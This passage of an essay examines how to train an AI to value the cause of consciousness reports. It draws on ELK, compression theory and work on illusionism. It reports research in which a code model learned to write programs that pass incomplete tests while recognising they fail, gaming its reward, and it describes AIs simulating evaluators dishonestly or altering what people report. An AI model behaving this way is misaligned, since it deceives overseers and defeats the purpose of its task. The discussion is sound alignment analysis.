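where L(H) is the number of bits needed to describe the hypothesis and L(D | H) is the number needed to describe the data with its help.

Here is an invented example. Builders give an AI recordings of 1,000 people's brains and circumstances, each labelled "pain" or "no pain" according to what the person said. In 3% of the cases, or 30 people, the report doesn't match the experience. If the AI uses the concept "experience of pain", it must also record where the labels depart from it. For n cases with a proportion p of errors, this costs about n × H(p) bits, where H is the binary entropy:

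H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p).

H(0.03) is about 0.194 bits per label, so listing the errors in 1,000 labels takes about 194 bits. "Whatever triggers the report" predicts every label and needs no such list. Its description will be longer, since it has to cover employers and nervousness as well as pain, but a learner that minimizes total description length will choose it if the difference is less than 194 bits.

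Whether 194 bits is a lot depends on what the AI already knows. An AI that had to build a theory of human motives from nothing would need far more. But one that has learned to predict human conversation may already have both concepts, in which case it only has to specify which one the label refers to. Picking one item from a list of a million takes 20 bits.

The comparison also changes as the builders add data, because the description of a concept stays the same length however many cases it covers, while the information needed to correct its errors grows with each case. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) uses this to predict which features a neural network will rely on. For example, a program that sorts pictures into water birds and land birds should use the background when it has little data, because the background is simple, though unreliable.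 With more data it should use the bird's own features. With more still, it may move on to complicated cues about where each picture came from, which improve its score in training but fail elsewhere. There is then a range in which the program has enough data to abandon the background but too little to justify the complicated cues.

The same should hold for pain. Suppose, again with invented figures, that "cries out or grimaces" takes 500 bits to describe and gets 15% of the labels wrong, "experience of pain" takes 1,500 bits and gets 3% wrong, and "whatever triggers the report" takes 3,500 bits and gets none wrong. The total costs in bits are:

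| Cases | Cries out or grimaces | Experience of pain | Whatever triggers the report | Shortest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,110 | 1,694 | 3,500 | Cries out or grimaces |
| 5,000 | 3,549 | 2,472 | 3,500 | Experience of pain |
| 20,000 | 12,697 | 5,388 | 3,500 | Whatever triggers the report |

The AI would have the right concept after training on between about 2,400 and 10,300 cases. Collecting more examples, engineers' usual response when a classifier performs badly, would eventually take it past that range. Better labels would help more. If only 1% of cases were mislabeled, the AI would not switch to aiming at the report until about 24,800 cases.

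Marty and colleagues tested their theory on pictures of handwritten digits with added colours and watermarks. They report that the networks moved from one feature to the next in the same order as an ideal compressor. This gives some support for treating networks as ideal compressors, but real networks are not known to find the shortest description in general. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) reviews attempts to explain networks' good generalisation by their preference for simple models, and finds that no proof connects an individual model's simplicity to successful generalisation.

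The figure of 194 bits also depends on the AI being able to predict all 30 errors. It could learn that waiters hide injuries from their employers, but it could not predict a clerk's random typing mistakes unless it could observe what caused them. If 15 of the errors were random, it would have to list those under either concept, which would take about 112 bits, and the report concept would save only 82. Mistakes that follow a pattern are the ones that endanger the goal, and mistakes about experience often follow one because people have reasons to hide or exaggerate pain.

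### If no label were wrong

Builders might try to remove the errors, for instance by using only careful reports from people with no reason to mislead anyone. This would help, but it would not settle which concept the AI had learned. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explains why, using the example of an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. The AI can predict what the vault's camera will show after any series of actions, including some that would leave a picture of a diamond but no diamond in the vault. Because the AI predicts the picture correctly in these cases, it must in some sense have the information that the diamond is gone. The builders therefore train an extra part of the system, the reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there, using simple cases in which humans are sure of the answer.

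Two reporters would do equally well in that training if the human labellers made no mistakes. The direct translator looks up what the AI believes about the diamond and puts it into human terms. The human simulator works out what a human would believe after watching the video. If the labellers do make a mistake, training favours the simulator, because it copies the mistake. The two reporters give different answers only in cases too difficult for humans to judge, which are the cases the builders wanted help with.

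An AI trained on adults who report their pain carefully could learn to answer "Is it in pain?" from its own model of the nervous system, or it could learn to answer as a well-informed human would. Both methods would give the same answers about those adults. But newborns and octopuses can't tell us whether they are in pain, and an AI using the second method would only repeat our own guesses about them.

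In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove two theorems that bear on this question. They model the AI's surroundings as a network of causes and call an AI robustly capable if it acts optimally however conditions shift. They first prove that if evaluators make mistakes the AI can learn to predict, every robustly capable AI will simulate the evaluator and give dishonest answers. They also prove that if evaluators make no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere, a training method that doesn't favor some robustly capable AIs over others may still produce one that simulates the evaluator.

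The word "impossibility" in their title overstates the practical result. The second theorem rules out a guarantee but doesn't show how likely the bad outcome is. It also allows for a method that favors one outcome over another, such as one that rewards a system for how it arrives at its answers. But the proofs make the builders' task easier by assuming that the AI and the humans divide the world into the same variables. An ontological crisis would break that assumption. Friedl and colleagues ask what would count as an honest answer to a question about something that has no counterpart in the AI's model.

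### Changing what causes the reports

The first theorem also applies only where the AI's answers can affect its reward but not anything else that determines that reward. An AI with a goal about sentience would act on people, who cause the reports. So besides learning the wrong concept, it could change the facts that the concept depends on.

Compare two ways of writing the goal:

- Current-cause wording: protect whatever causes humans to report that they are conscious, at the time when the AI acts.
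- Time-fixed wording: protect whatever actually caused humans to report that they were conscious before anyone built the AI.

Under the current-cause wording, an AI that found human brains hard to protect could give everybody an implant that produced the same sentences, and protect the implant instead. It could also persuade people to stop saying that they are conscious, which would leave it nothing to protect. To prevent this, the fixed reading of the causal definition also needs to specify a date, because the actual world includes future humans whom the AI has altered.

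| What happens | Current-cause wording | Time-fixed wording |
|---|---|---|
| The AI gives everyone an implant that speaks for them | "Sentience" now refers to the implant's workings | "Sentience" still refers to what caused the earlier reports |
| The AI persuades everyone to deny being conscious | "Sentience" refers to nothing | No change |
| Somebody falsifies old medical and laboratory records | Little effect | No change in what the word refers to, but anyone who relies on the records may be misled about it |
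| People choose to replace their neurons with silicon | "Sentience" includes the silicon process | The answer depends on what counts as the same kind |

The time-fixed wording is better because nothing the AI does can alter what made people talk about pain in, say, 1990. An AI that really had this goal would also have no reason to falsify the records, since that would change its evidence but not the past.

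But it might be hard to train an AI to have this goal. Every ordinary example comes from a time when no AI had altered what people say, so both wordings of the goal fit all of them. Friedl and colleagues call this goal-environment ambiguity, where two goals reward the same behaviour in training but different behaviour later. The builders could add examples that separate the goals, such as actors reading complaints from a script, and label the actors as not in pain. An AI might learn from these to disregard scripted complaints but still count reports that it had altered by a method nobody had thought to include.

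The date raises smaller difficulties. Developers build AI systems in stages and keep updating them, so there may be no clear moment when the AI began to exist. Earlier AI systems may already have influenced how people talk about their own minds, which is a reason to choose an early date, but an early date leaves fewer brain recordings to study. The time-fixed wording also doesn't specify which of the many past causes it refers to, so the builders still need one of the selection rules.

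### A model that knew its programs were wrong

Experiments suggest that the danger is real, though its form differs a little from the strawberry example. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained several language models to write programs, using a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters for their main experiments. The reward was the share of tests that a program passed, but the tests were deliberately incomplete, so a program could pass them without solving the problem. A complete set of tests, not used in training, measured whether the programs worked.

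The pass rate on the incomplete tests rose to 86%. The pass rate on the complete tests reached 49% about 100 steps into training, then fell to 12%. By the end, nearly two thirds of the programs passed the incomplete tests but failed the complete ones.

Beigi and colleagues also tested what the model had learned during training. At intervals, they showed it the same set of programs, all of which passed the incomplete tests without solving the problem. At step 40, the model's written reasoning treated 82% of these programs as correct. By step 200, it treated only 14% as correct and identified 74% as wrong. From the model's internal activity, they could also detect two separate assessments, "this program solves the task" and "the tests will accept this program", with scores of 0.86 and 0.90 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

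The model could tell whether a program worked, yet it increasingly wrote programs that did not, so training had not replaced the right concept with the wrong one. This suggests the compression example may oversimplify the question. A capable AI might have accurate concepts of both pain and what makes people complain, and training might connect only the second to its behavior.

When Beigi and colleagues switched to the complete tests partway through training, the share of programs that cheated quickly fell from 40% to 3%, but the model's ability to recognise the gap between the tests and the task hardly changed. After they restored the incomplete tests, the share that cheated rose back to 25% within 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time.

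That experiment was in programming, and the experimenters had knowingly left gaps in the tests. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a similar result in legal reasoning, on a small set of 84 test cases. The reward depended on surface features of the answers and carried no penalty for failing to commit to a conclusion. The model learned to give non-committal answers, which raised its score without making it right more often. In both experiments, the researchers could detect the failure because they had a separate standard of correctness. For pain, there is no complete set of tests to compare the reports with, so an AI that had learned to satisfy the reports might look entirely successful.

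### Keeping the concept upstream

The most direct remedy would be to restrict what the AI's concept may include. Yudkowsky considers a learning algorithm that looks for a simple relation between the objects on the pedestal and the button presses, without using a model of the person who presses the button. He worries that the AI might still describe the strawberry by properties so complicated that they amounted to a model of that person's psychology. In the case of pain, "a brain state of the sort this patient complains about" looks like a description of a brain state but identifies that state by the patient's complaints.

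He doesn't think the problem is hopeless. Builders might detect when a description of the object starts to include facts about the labeller, or might stop the concept from becoming more complicated once the AI has learned it well enough. With the invented figures above, a limit of 2,000 bits would exclude "whatever triggers the report" however many cases the AI saw. The limit would fail if the AI could already refer to that concept in 20 bits.

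Separating the cause from the report is harder for pain than for strawberries. The strawberry is on the pedestal and the labeller is across the room, so "ignore the labeller" is a clear instruction. But the cook is both the labeller and the place where the pain is. An AI that ignored everything about her would ignore the pain, and if it traced the causes of her report back far enough, it would be left with the hot pan. The builders would have to say where in her brain the labelling begins. They could do this if philosophers and neuroscientists had agreed on the right link in the causal chain and could locate it, but then the builders would hardly need the causal definition.

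Another approach is to use other effects of the cause as well as the report. Alignment Research Center's *Finding gliders in the game of life* proposes to locate a thing inside an AI's model of the world by searching for the reason certain outputs of the model are correlated. This is close to the causal definition, but it is applied inside the AI. As with super-explanatory properties, the cook's other reactions could help the AI identify the first-order state rather than her speech. The choice of effects would matter, because a hand pulls back from a hot pan by a spinal reflex, so "she pulls back" and "she says it hurts" may be correlated because of a nerve signal that comes before any pain.

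Other proposals are meant to favour the direct translator over the simulator. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses one that rewards a reporter for answers that vary more with the state of the AI's model, on the assumption that a simulator ignores most of that state. The counterexample is a simulator that uses the state as a source of random numbers to choose among answers a human would find plausible. Its answers would vary with the state but would not reflect what the AI believed.

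*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes telling the model during training how good the oversight is in each case, then asking it in use to behave as it would under an ideal evaluator. Builders could similarly label reports of pain by how reliable they are, from a frightened patient's hurried answer to a practised observer's careful one, and ask the model what an ideal observer would report. That might remove the waiter's lie, but it would not remove an error that every human observer shares, because no training example would be free of that error.

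### Asking people what they meant

An AI that noticed the ambiguity could ask about it, but Yudkowsky thinks it would have to do so in words, by describing the possible concepts or some imaginary cases in detail. If it tried out real cases, the answers would come through the same channel it could manipulate. It might ask, "If I gave you a device that made you say you were in pain when nothing hurt, would that be pain?" Nearly everyone would say no, which would rule out the crudest reading.

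Asking people would be less useful for finer distinctions. They can say whether they meant real strawberries because they know roughly what the alternatives are. If the AI asked whether they meant the first-order state or the introspective representation of it, most would have no opinion, and the rest would disagree. Asking works best when people already know what they mean, but they would have chosen the causal definition because they didn't know what they meant by sentience. A very capable AI might also be able to predict the answers, or influence them by how it phrased the questions.

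The builders could instead question the AI. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) compares a model's stated probability for an event with the belief that best explains all its other answers about the same case. For the most capable models, the stated probability alone gave over 90% of the predictive performance of the full inferred belief, and weaker models did much worse. This suggests that a capable model's statements may match what guides its other answers. But an AI that used "pain" to mean whatever triggers complaints could state consistent beliefs about pain without meaning what the builders mean by the word.

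Researchers could also test a remedy on a small scale first. In *Identifying causal goal concepts from sensory data*, Yudkowsky asks for an algorithm that has a causal model of its surroundings, can form concepts at any level of that model, and can fake its own sensory data, but still pursues the real object. He suggests elsewhere that the test should include a labeller who makes regular mistakes, and should give the algorithm new ways to interfere with the labels as the test proceeds. A simulated world with simulated injuries could meet these conditions. Success there would show that the method can work when somebody knows the right answer, as the simulation's programmer would.

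### A few examples and a human point of view

An AI might be able to learn what "pain" refers to from a handful of labelled cases, as people learn words, if it first built a detailed model of the world without labels. With 20 cases and an error rate of 3%, recording the errors would take about 4 bits on average, so the AI would have little reason to prefer a more elaborate concept that accounted for them. But 20 cases are also compatible with many concepts, and the AI's choice among them would depend on which ones were simple in its model of the world. If that model differed from ours, the simplest concept might be one that no human has.

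Charlie Steiner argues in *The artificial intentional stance* that an AI would have to see the world partly as we do to interpret what humans refer to. The intentional stance is Daniel Dennett's term for predicting people by their beliefs and desires rather than by their physics. Steiner considers an AI that models a person as having desires and everything else as physics, and is told that the person wants to eat a strawberry. "Eat" and "strawberry" belong to the human picture of the world as much as "want" does, so describing only the person in human terms isn't enough. The AI also needs a second model of the whole world in human terms, and it needs to plan with that model.

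He doubts that the usual kind of training could produce one. Training for accurate prediction gives the AI its own best model, which the human model is supposed to differ from. Asking for the most efficient model wouldn't pick out the human model either, since people in different periods have used different psychologies to understand one another. The AI would have to learn from humans how they think about people.

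This could well keep an AI from confusing the cook's pain with her vocal cords, because ordinary people don't confuse them. It fits less well with the causal definition, which was meant to work even if people are wrong about the nature of experience. An AI that understood "pain" only as people do would share their mistakes about it. If it were free to correct them, it would have to rely on its own model, in which the trigger of the report may be the simplest thing to find. Perhaps it could use the human model to find roughly what people mean and its own model to investigate what that is. Steiner doesn't offer a practical way to use the human model like this, and he leaves open whether such an AI could be trusted in surroundings it had designed itself.

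## If illusionism is true, would the cause of the reports still matter morally?

Suppose the training succeeds, and the AI attends to the brain state that causes the cook's reports rather than to the reports themselves. It then discovers that illusionism is true, and that nothing in her has the felt quality her pain seems to her to have. As the causal definition is worded, "sentience" would still refer to either the state that introspection misrepresents or the mechanism that misrepresents it, but this wouldn't guarantee that what it refers to is worth protecting.

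If illusionism is true, whether the cook's pain still matters depends on what we minded about it. The case resembles that of the unicorn horns, many of them narwhal tusks, that Europeans once bought for large sums as protection from poison. Even if we say that "unicorn horn" had referred to narwhal tusks all along, a buyer who was afraid of poison wasted his money, while a buyer who only wanted something handsome for the wall lost nothing.

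### If people had valued warmth

Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* argues that, by default, we should keep valuing the same things when we learn what they consist of. It imagines people who value warmth for its own sake and want the world to be warm whether or not they feel it. Scientists then prove that heat is the disordered motion of particles. Picturing moving particles doesn't make anyone feel warm, so some people conclude that warmth was never real and their nerves had deceived them. Others conclude that warm water is as warm as ever, and that they now know what its warmth consists of.

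The article defends the second group's view. Its rule is that when X turns out to be composed of Y, we should start by feeling about Y as we felt about X, though other considerations may change this. Our emotions respond to the picture of the world we were born with, and we never had reason to expect physics to match it. On the article's reading, someone who says "there is really no such thing as heat" is claiming that only a basic and irreducible kind of heat would be worth having, which is a claim about value even though it seems to report a discovery. People who grew up knowing about the particles would probably never think to say it.

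The article describes three agents that might face this discovery:

1. A confused agent still has its old feelings about warmth and doesn't know what to do with them. It wants to resolve the tension.
2. Another agent has erased every feeling about warmth. It doesn't value warmth and doesn't want to.
3. A third agent values the motion of particles as people used to value warmth.

The second and third agents are both consistent, and neither wants to become the other. The article admits that a desire for consistency therefore doesn't settle which of them the confused agent should become. It appeals instead to the confused person's existing intuitions, and says that it isn't especially sensible to end up valuing nothing. This won't persuade the second agent, but the third agent would be equally unmoved by arguments for giving up warmth.

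Humans resemble the first agent even when they admire one of the others. Arbital suggests that this may be lucky, because someone half persuaded that warmth is worthless still has the old feelings and may go back to valuing it. An AI that could edit its own goals might lack this protection. If it deleted sentience from its goals after reading the illusionists, it might have no remaining motive to restore it. The causal definition guards against this by making the AI the third kind of agent from the start, but the builders would have to commit the AI to valuing the cause of the reports before they knew what that cause was.

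### When the old picture was wrong

Moving particles do everything people expected of heat, such as melting ice and passing from hot things to cold ones. The default rule is easy to accept here because heat really is made of them. But if illusionism is true, nothing has the felt quality of pain, so that quality isn't made of anything. Arbital lists subjective experience among the things we should go on valuing but doesn't work through this possibility, though two of its other examples are similar.

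In one analogy, people accept the old caloric theory, which says that heat is a fluid, and come to believe that they value the fluid itself. When they learn that it doesn't exist, they could look for the thing most like it, which might be electricity. According to the article, they would do better to return to their original liking for warmth and attach it to the moving particles. Similarly, someone who thought that goodness was whatever God wanted, and then stopped believing in God, would do better to return to the moral feelings that came before the theory than to look for the nearest thing to a God.

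The other example is a species of aliens born with the sense that their Hive Queen knows everything. They have always made this mistake, so they have no earlier feelings to go back to. They might decide to accept commands from a queen who merely knows a great deal, or try to build one who knows more.

Illusionists think introspection's mistake about pain is also inborn and survives even in people who reject it. In that respect we are like the aliens. But some beliefs about pain are more like the caloric theory. A philosopher who concluded from her own arguments that pain is non-physical could give up that belief and still want her headache to stop. It is harder to say whether the belief that pain is bad because of how it feels is part of our inborn picture or a theory about it.

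If introspection misrepresents the cook's pain, the article's approach suggests that our concern should pass to the state it misrepresents, not to the mechanism that makes the mistake. Similarly, when people learned that the Sun doesn't go around the Earth, they kept their feelings about the Sun and didn't transfer them to the part of the visual system that makes it seem to move. But the Sun still gave the light and warmth people had valued. An illusionist has to show that the state in the cook's brain likewise keeps whatever made her pain bad.

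### Piotr's nights

Kammerer, himself an illusionist, doubts in *The normative challenge for illusionist views of consciousness* (2019) that this can be done completely. He imagines a man, Piotr, who really has phenomenal consciousness. Every night Piotr wakes up and spends an hour in the worst pain imaginable, unable to move or speak. Then he goes back to sleep, and by morning he has forgotten everything. The episodes leave no trauma and don't affect his behaviour. An AI trained to satisfy people's reports would never learn about them. Nearly everyone thinks these hours are bad for Piotr because of how they feel.

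Kammerer takes this to support a thesis he calls Phenomenal Value, that some ordinary phenomenal states, such as felt pain, are good or bad in themselves, or would be if they existed. An illusionist can accept this, just as somebody who doesn't believe in dragons can agree that a dragon would be frightening. A stronger thesis, Exclusive Phenomenal Value, adds that nothing else in the world is good or bad in itself. Together these give illusionists three options:

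| Option | Would felt pain be bad in itself? | Is anything that actually exists good or bad in itself? | What follows if illusionism is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nihilist | Yes | No | Nothing matters |
| Moderate | Yes | Yes | Pain is bad, but probably less bad than people think |
| Conservative | No | Presumably | Pain may be as bad as people think |

Kammerer makes the moderate option more attractive by describing Piotr's zombie twin, who is in the same physical state for the same hour but feels nothing. In the purely functional sense, the twin judges that everything is awful and desperately wants it to stop. Many people will have some sympathy for him, which suggests that his state matters to some degree. But Kammerer finds it hard to believe that it is as bad as Piotr's. If a felt quality would make pain bad, and pain without it were exactly as bad for some other reason, two separate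 sources of badness would match in every case, which he thinks would be an amazing coincidence.

So he concludes that illusionists who accept Phenomenal Value should probably think that pain matters less than they used to. This could make torture and factory farming less bad than we suppose. In a footnote, he says that someone who thought only conscious states mattered could reduce all of these values together without changing their order. But if someone also values other things, reducing only the value of conscious states can change their priorities. Suppose that an AI gives 10 points to sparing the cook an hour of pain, 4 to sparing a mouse an hour of pain, and 7 to preserving a medieval painting for its own sake. If it becomes an illusionist and halves the values it gives to sparing pain, it will still help the cook before the mouse, but it will now save the painting before helping the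 cook.

Kammerer also thinks it is hard for an illusionist to say how we know that pain is bad. A realist can answer that we know it through introspection, but an illusionist holds that introspection is systematically wrong about our states, so it may also be wrong about their value. Kammerer is attracted to the idea that we learn that pain is bad through empathy with other people, but notes that people can also feel empathy for inanimate objects.

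He thinks the best account of why pain is bad is that it includes a frustrated desire or an attitude of dislike. This leads to another problem, because an anaesthetised patient's brain may contain unconscious states that resemble pain and include something like a desire for it to stop. We don't worry much about these states, but this account makes it difficult to say why conscious pain should matter so much more. An AI that adopted the account might have to care about these unconscious states too.

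### What makes a burn bad

Frankish (2024) defends something close to the conservative option in *The Ethical Implications of Illusionism*. He begins with Galen Strawson's complaint that if illusionists are right, nobody has ever suffered. Frankish compares the illusionist to Hippocrates, who denied that epilepsy was a divine affliction but accepted that people had seizures, which both sides could recognise on sight. Similarly, if somebody punches Frankish on the nose, he enters a state that he dislikes very much and has learned to call pain. Realists and illusionists agree that he is in this state but disagree about what it is.

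Frankish then asks what we do when we imagine Piotr. He himself remembers the worst pain he has had, imagines something worse, and adds the thought that this state is irreducibly subjective, meaning that no description of what it does could capture it. But if illusionism is true, the pain he remembers was a complex functional state. Imagining Piotr's hour then means imagining the same kind of state and adding a theory about it, which doesn't make the pain worse. He writes, "What I find distressing about pain isn't that it poses a hard problem." The zombie twin seems better off only because we imagine him differently. We think of a short list of functional states instead of remembering a real pain, and the list leaves out nearly everything that happens in somebody who is suffering.

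Frankish argues that pain is bad because of what it does to us. It takes over our attention, disrupts our thoughts, makes us anxious and helpless, and gives us an overwhelming desire for relief. He supports this with an imagined case in which someone has the felt quality of pain without these reactions. Piotr is not tense, frightened or distracted, wants nothing to change, and doesn't believe that he is in pain, but he is in agony. Frankish doubts that he can imagine this, and he doesn't think it would be worse than having all the reactions without the felt quality.

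Kammerer had described a similar separation, with the opposite result. His character Andrei feels nothing but bliss for an hour each night, while his brain and his functional attitudes are exactly like Piotr's. Kammerer finds it extremely intuitive that Andrei is better off than Piotr. But Andrei's brain produces the judgement that he is in agony, and if he could speak he would beg for help. Our only reason to think he feels bliss is that Kammerer stipulates it. Both cases separate the feeling from every thought and desire about it, which nobody has experienced, so it is hard to rely much on either.

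Kammerer thinks the best reply for someone who rejects Phenomenal Value is that we can't judge such cases fairly because we never fully stop believing in phenomenal consciousness. If this were right, the intuition should disappear in people who are thoroughly convinced of illusionism, but he finds that he still has it.

Frankish has the stronger argument on whether pain would still matter. It is very hard to describe the cook's state in full, including her attention fixed on her hand and her overwhelming urge for relief, and then deny that it is a reason to fetch cold water. It is less clear whether pain would matter exactly as much as before. His argument shows that our intuitions about Piotr and his twin are unreliable, but they could still be correct.

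The account also affects what an AI should protect. If the badness is in the reactions, patients on morphine who feel their pain without minding it have little left of what made it bad, and an AI that protected people only from the pain signal would help them very little. It also isn't obvious that every state people report is worth protecting. "I see red" and "it hurts" are both consciousness reports, but someone who sees a red wall may have no strong reaction to it. The causal definition uses "sentience" in the broad sense, but Frankish's explanation of badness applies to the narrow one.

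### Before the ankle hurts

Frankish also argues that a creature doesn't matter more because it is subject to the illusion. He considers the opposing view that if people value their inner lives, perhaps the illusion of having one is valuable, and creatures without it matter less. He answers that the illusion is not a substitute for phenomenal consciousness and doesn't itself add value to anything. He thinks the first-order state and the reactions that make it up are what matter. Introspection can make somebody's situation better or worse by giving them more to react to. A patient who thinks about her pain may worry about her health, but she may also find comfort that a less reflective animal couldn't.

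If he is right, an AI should protect an injured animal that has no model of its own mind. But an intuition that Kammerer quotes from Muehlhauser seems to count against this. Muehlhauser imagines spraining his ankle during a football match and not noticing for five seconds. Then the pain floods in, and he thinks that whatever this is, he hopes nothing like it happens to fish. When he considers what was going on before he noticed, he isn't sure that he would care if that were all that happened in a fish. (He offers this as an intuition and not as his considered judgement.)

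The first half of this thought is close to the causal definition. Muehlhauser points to "whatever this is" and cares about it without knowing its nature, and he could go on doing so if illusionism were true. The second half suggests that the injury signal isn't enough, perhaps because pain matters only when the brain represents it as an experience. But before he noticed the injury, his attention was still on the game and he had no desire for relief, so the reactions that Frankish considers important had hardly begun. To separate the two explanations, we would need a creature that has all of these reactions but no model of its own states, and some animals may be like this.

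### Without a magic bullet

Kammerer (2022), in *Ethics Without Sentience*, argues that rejecting illusionism wouldn't be enough for an AI's builders to avoid this dispute. He assumes that the mind is material, so phenomenal consciousness either doesn't exist or is a physical process very different from what introspection suggests. If introspection is wrong about the nature of consciousness, our strong impression that consciousness matters more than anything else in the mind may be wrong too. And if consciousness is a physical process, there may be no definite answer about which processes count as conscious, which would make it a poor basis for dividing creatures sharply into those that matter and those that don't.

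Kammerer complains that people use sentience as a "magic bullet", a single property that gives its possessors a special moral status. They also treat it as a black box, because they are confident that it confers this status but don't agree on what it is or how it does so. He compares it to the will of God. People who disagreed about what God wanted could still agree that everyone should obey him. This turned the question of what to do into a factual question about what God wanted, which people continued to argue about.

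The builders of an AI with the causal definition would tell it to protect whatever causes humans to report that they are conscious, before anyone knew what that cause was. The AI's research would then identify only what the cause is. If the builders wanted the AI to check whether the cause deserved protection, they would have to add this to its goal separately.

Leonard Dung has defended the importance of sentience against Kammerer's arguments, and Kammerer replied in 2024 that Dung's defence had three flaws. Others have reached conclusions similar to Kammerer's without relying on illusionism. In *It might not matter very much whether insects are conscious*, Levy (2020) argues that mental states which may lack phenomenal properties can do much to give an animal moral standing. If so, we may have reasons to treat an insect well even if we haven't settled whether it feels anything.

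Desires are an obvious replacement for sentience, but they may face the same difficulties. It isn't clear whether a bacterium that swims towards sugar has desires, or whether only something more complicated does. Our own desires also seem important to us partly because of how they feel, so if we distrust introspection about pain, we should presumably distrust it about desire as well. Kammerer warns against looking for another property that would divide creatures into two groups. He thinks animal ethics can survive without sentience, but that we shouldn't expect it to stay the same.

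### Machines without an inner light

Frankish expects illusionism to make ethics easier. If consciousness were irreducibly subjective, we could never check which creatures had it, and he compares basing ethics on it to basing economics on a hidden essence of value with no reliable connection to prices. Illusionists can instead study what a creature is sensitive to and how it reacts. He suggests recording its responses to a standard range of stimuli and using them to locate it in what he calls "consciousness space". We would then ask how we should care about the creature, given what it is like, rather than whether to care about it at all.

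This implies that there may be no deep fact about which machines are conscious. Some illusionists compare the question with whether a virus is alive. A virus has genes and evolves, but it can't reproduce without a host cell. A biologist who knows all this isn't missing a further fact about whether it is alive. Similarly, an AI might have a model of its own attention, strong preferences and no body to injure. People with a complete description of these features could still disagree about whether to call it conscious. If illusionism is true, they wouldn't be disagreeing about anything hidden inside the machine.

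For the same reason, the yes-or-no form of the causal definition may be a mistake. An AI could use degrees of similarity to humans instead, but similarity is not the same as moral importance. A machine might resemble us in how it recognises colours and differ from us in everything that makes pain bad. Frankish accepts that research won't tell us how much weight to give another creature's suffering, so an AI that had finished the research would still need another way to set those weights.

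### A thousand beings or six hundred

An AI that was unsure what mattered could divide its confidence among several views and choose the action with the best expected result. For example, it might give a credence of 0.5 to the view that first-order states matter by themselves, 0.3 to the view that they matter only in beings with a self-model (a model of their own mental states), and 0.2 to the view that nothing matters. It can save either 1,000 beings that have only first-order states or 600 others that also have a self-model. Each being counts for one point on any view on which it matters.

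The larger group scores only on the first view, which gives 0.5 × 1,000 = 500. The smaller group scores on the first two views, which gives (0.5 + 0.3) × 600 = 480. The AI therefore saves the larger group. A modest change in its credences reverses the decision:

| Choice | Score with credences 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 | Score with credences 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Save 1,000 with first-order states alone | 500 | 400 |
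| Save 600 with both | 480 | 480 |

If p₁ and p₂ are the credences in the first two views, the larger group wins when

1,000 p₁ > 600 (p₁ + p₂), or p₁ / (p₁ + p₂) > 0.6.

This fraction is 0.625 in the first case and 0.5 in the second. The credence that nothing matters doesn't appear in it, because on that view both choices score zero. If the AI became 90% confident that nothing mattered and kept the first two credences in their original proportion, the scores would fall to 62.5 and 60, but it would still save the larger group. This gives us a practical reason to keep protecting sentient beings while we are unsure whether anything matters, since protecting them can't make things worse if nothing does.

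It matters, however, whether the third view denies value to everything or only to these beings. Suppose that the AI could instead save a great library, worth 550 points if anything has value. If the third view is complete nihilism, the library scores 0.8 × 550 = 440, and saving the 1,000 beings is better. But if the third view is only that none of these beings matter, the library scores the full 550 and the AI saves it. The third view still makes no difference to the choice between the two groups, but it now affects whether the AI saves either of them.

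The credences are also hard to interpret. Brain research could show the AI which beings have self-models, but not whether self-models matter. And if there is no fact about what matters, 0.5 can't be the probability that the first view is true. The builders might instead use the numbers to express how strongly people are drawn to each view after thinking about it. That would be a reasonable compromise, but the AI would then be dividing its concern between values rather than estimating how likely each view is to be true.

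The sum also counts a being that matters on the first view as equal to one that matters on the second, though neither view implies this. Someone who thinks that simple first-order states matter may think they matter only a little. If each being were worth 0.9 points on the first view and still 1 on the second, the larger group would score 0.5 × 900 = 450, and the smaller would score 0.5 × 540 + 0.3 × 600, which is also 450. If each being were worth less than 0.9 on the first view, the AI would save the 600.
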